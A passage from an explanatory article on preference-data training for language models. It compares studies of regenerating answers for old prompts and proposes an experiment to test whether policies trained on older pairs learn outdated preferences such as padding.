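Geng and colleagues had found the opposite with prompts from the same project. Training on their Qwen pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on the original pairs raised it to 54.8. The two studies used different policies, generating models and benchmarks, and it isn't clear which difference matters. In their main comparison, Curci and colleagues changed the judge as well as the answers, so part of the loss may come from using model size as the label.

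A separate experiment used no judge and changed mainly the number of generating models. It drew answers from nine models in three tiers of ability and always labeled the higher-tier model's answer as the winner. Compared with the average for a single pair of models, the gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one policy, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but fell slightly for a fourth. The original judged data still produced much larger gains, but the direction of the change fits the calculation, because a quirk of one model no longer marks the winner in every pair.

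### Old prompts with new answers

Curci and colleagues show that mixing many generating models stops an attribute from predicting the winner only if the attribute is unrelated to quality across the whole pool. If the stronger models of a period also tended to write longer answers, longer answers would still win more often, however many models contributed. This limits older public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose variety helped Zephyr so much but doesn't protect a later policy from habits that the better models of 2023 shared.

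We can't tell from the experiments with old prompts and new answers whether this has happened. Sun and colleagues kept the judge fixed but reported overall scores, so useful lessons about other attributes could have outweighed a wrong preference about one. Geng and colleagues averaged over benchmarks that mostly reward correct answers, so padding or needless caution would barely change the results. The poor results from Anthropic's 2022 data on hard chat pairs in NVIDIA's comparison are also ambiguous, because the cause could be the data's age or noisy labels.

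For a more direct test, researchers could take the prompts from one of these datasets and collect new answers from a pool of current models as varied as the original one. They would have the same judge label the old and new answers, then train a separate copy of one strong policy on each set. They would compare how often answers with a given attribute won in each set, and check whether the policy trained on the old pairs showed more of that attribute than people wanted. If longer answers won 60% of the old pairs and 45% of the new ones, and the policy trained on the old pairs padded its answers, it would have learned a preference that no longer held. A higher benchmark score after training on the new pairs would not be enough to show this, since the new answers could also have helped by being better, more varied or closer to what the policy writes.
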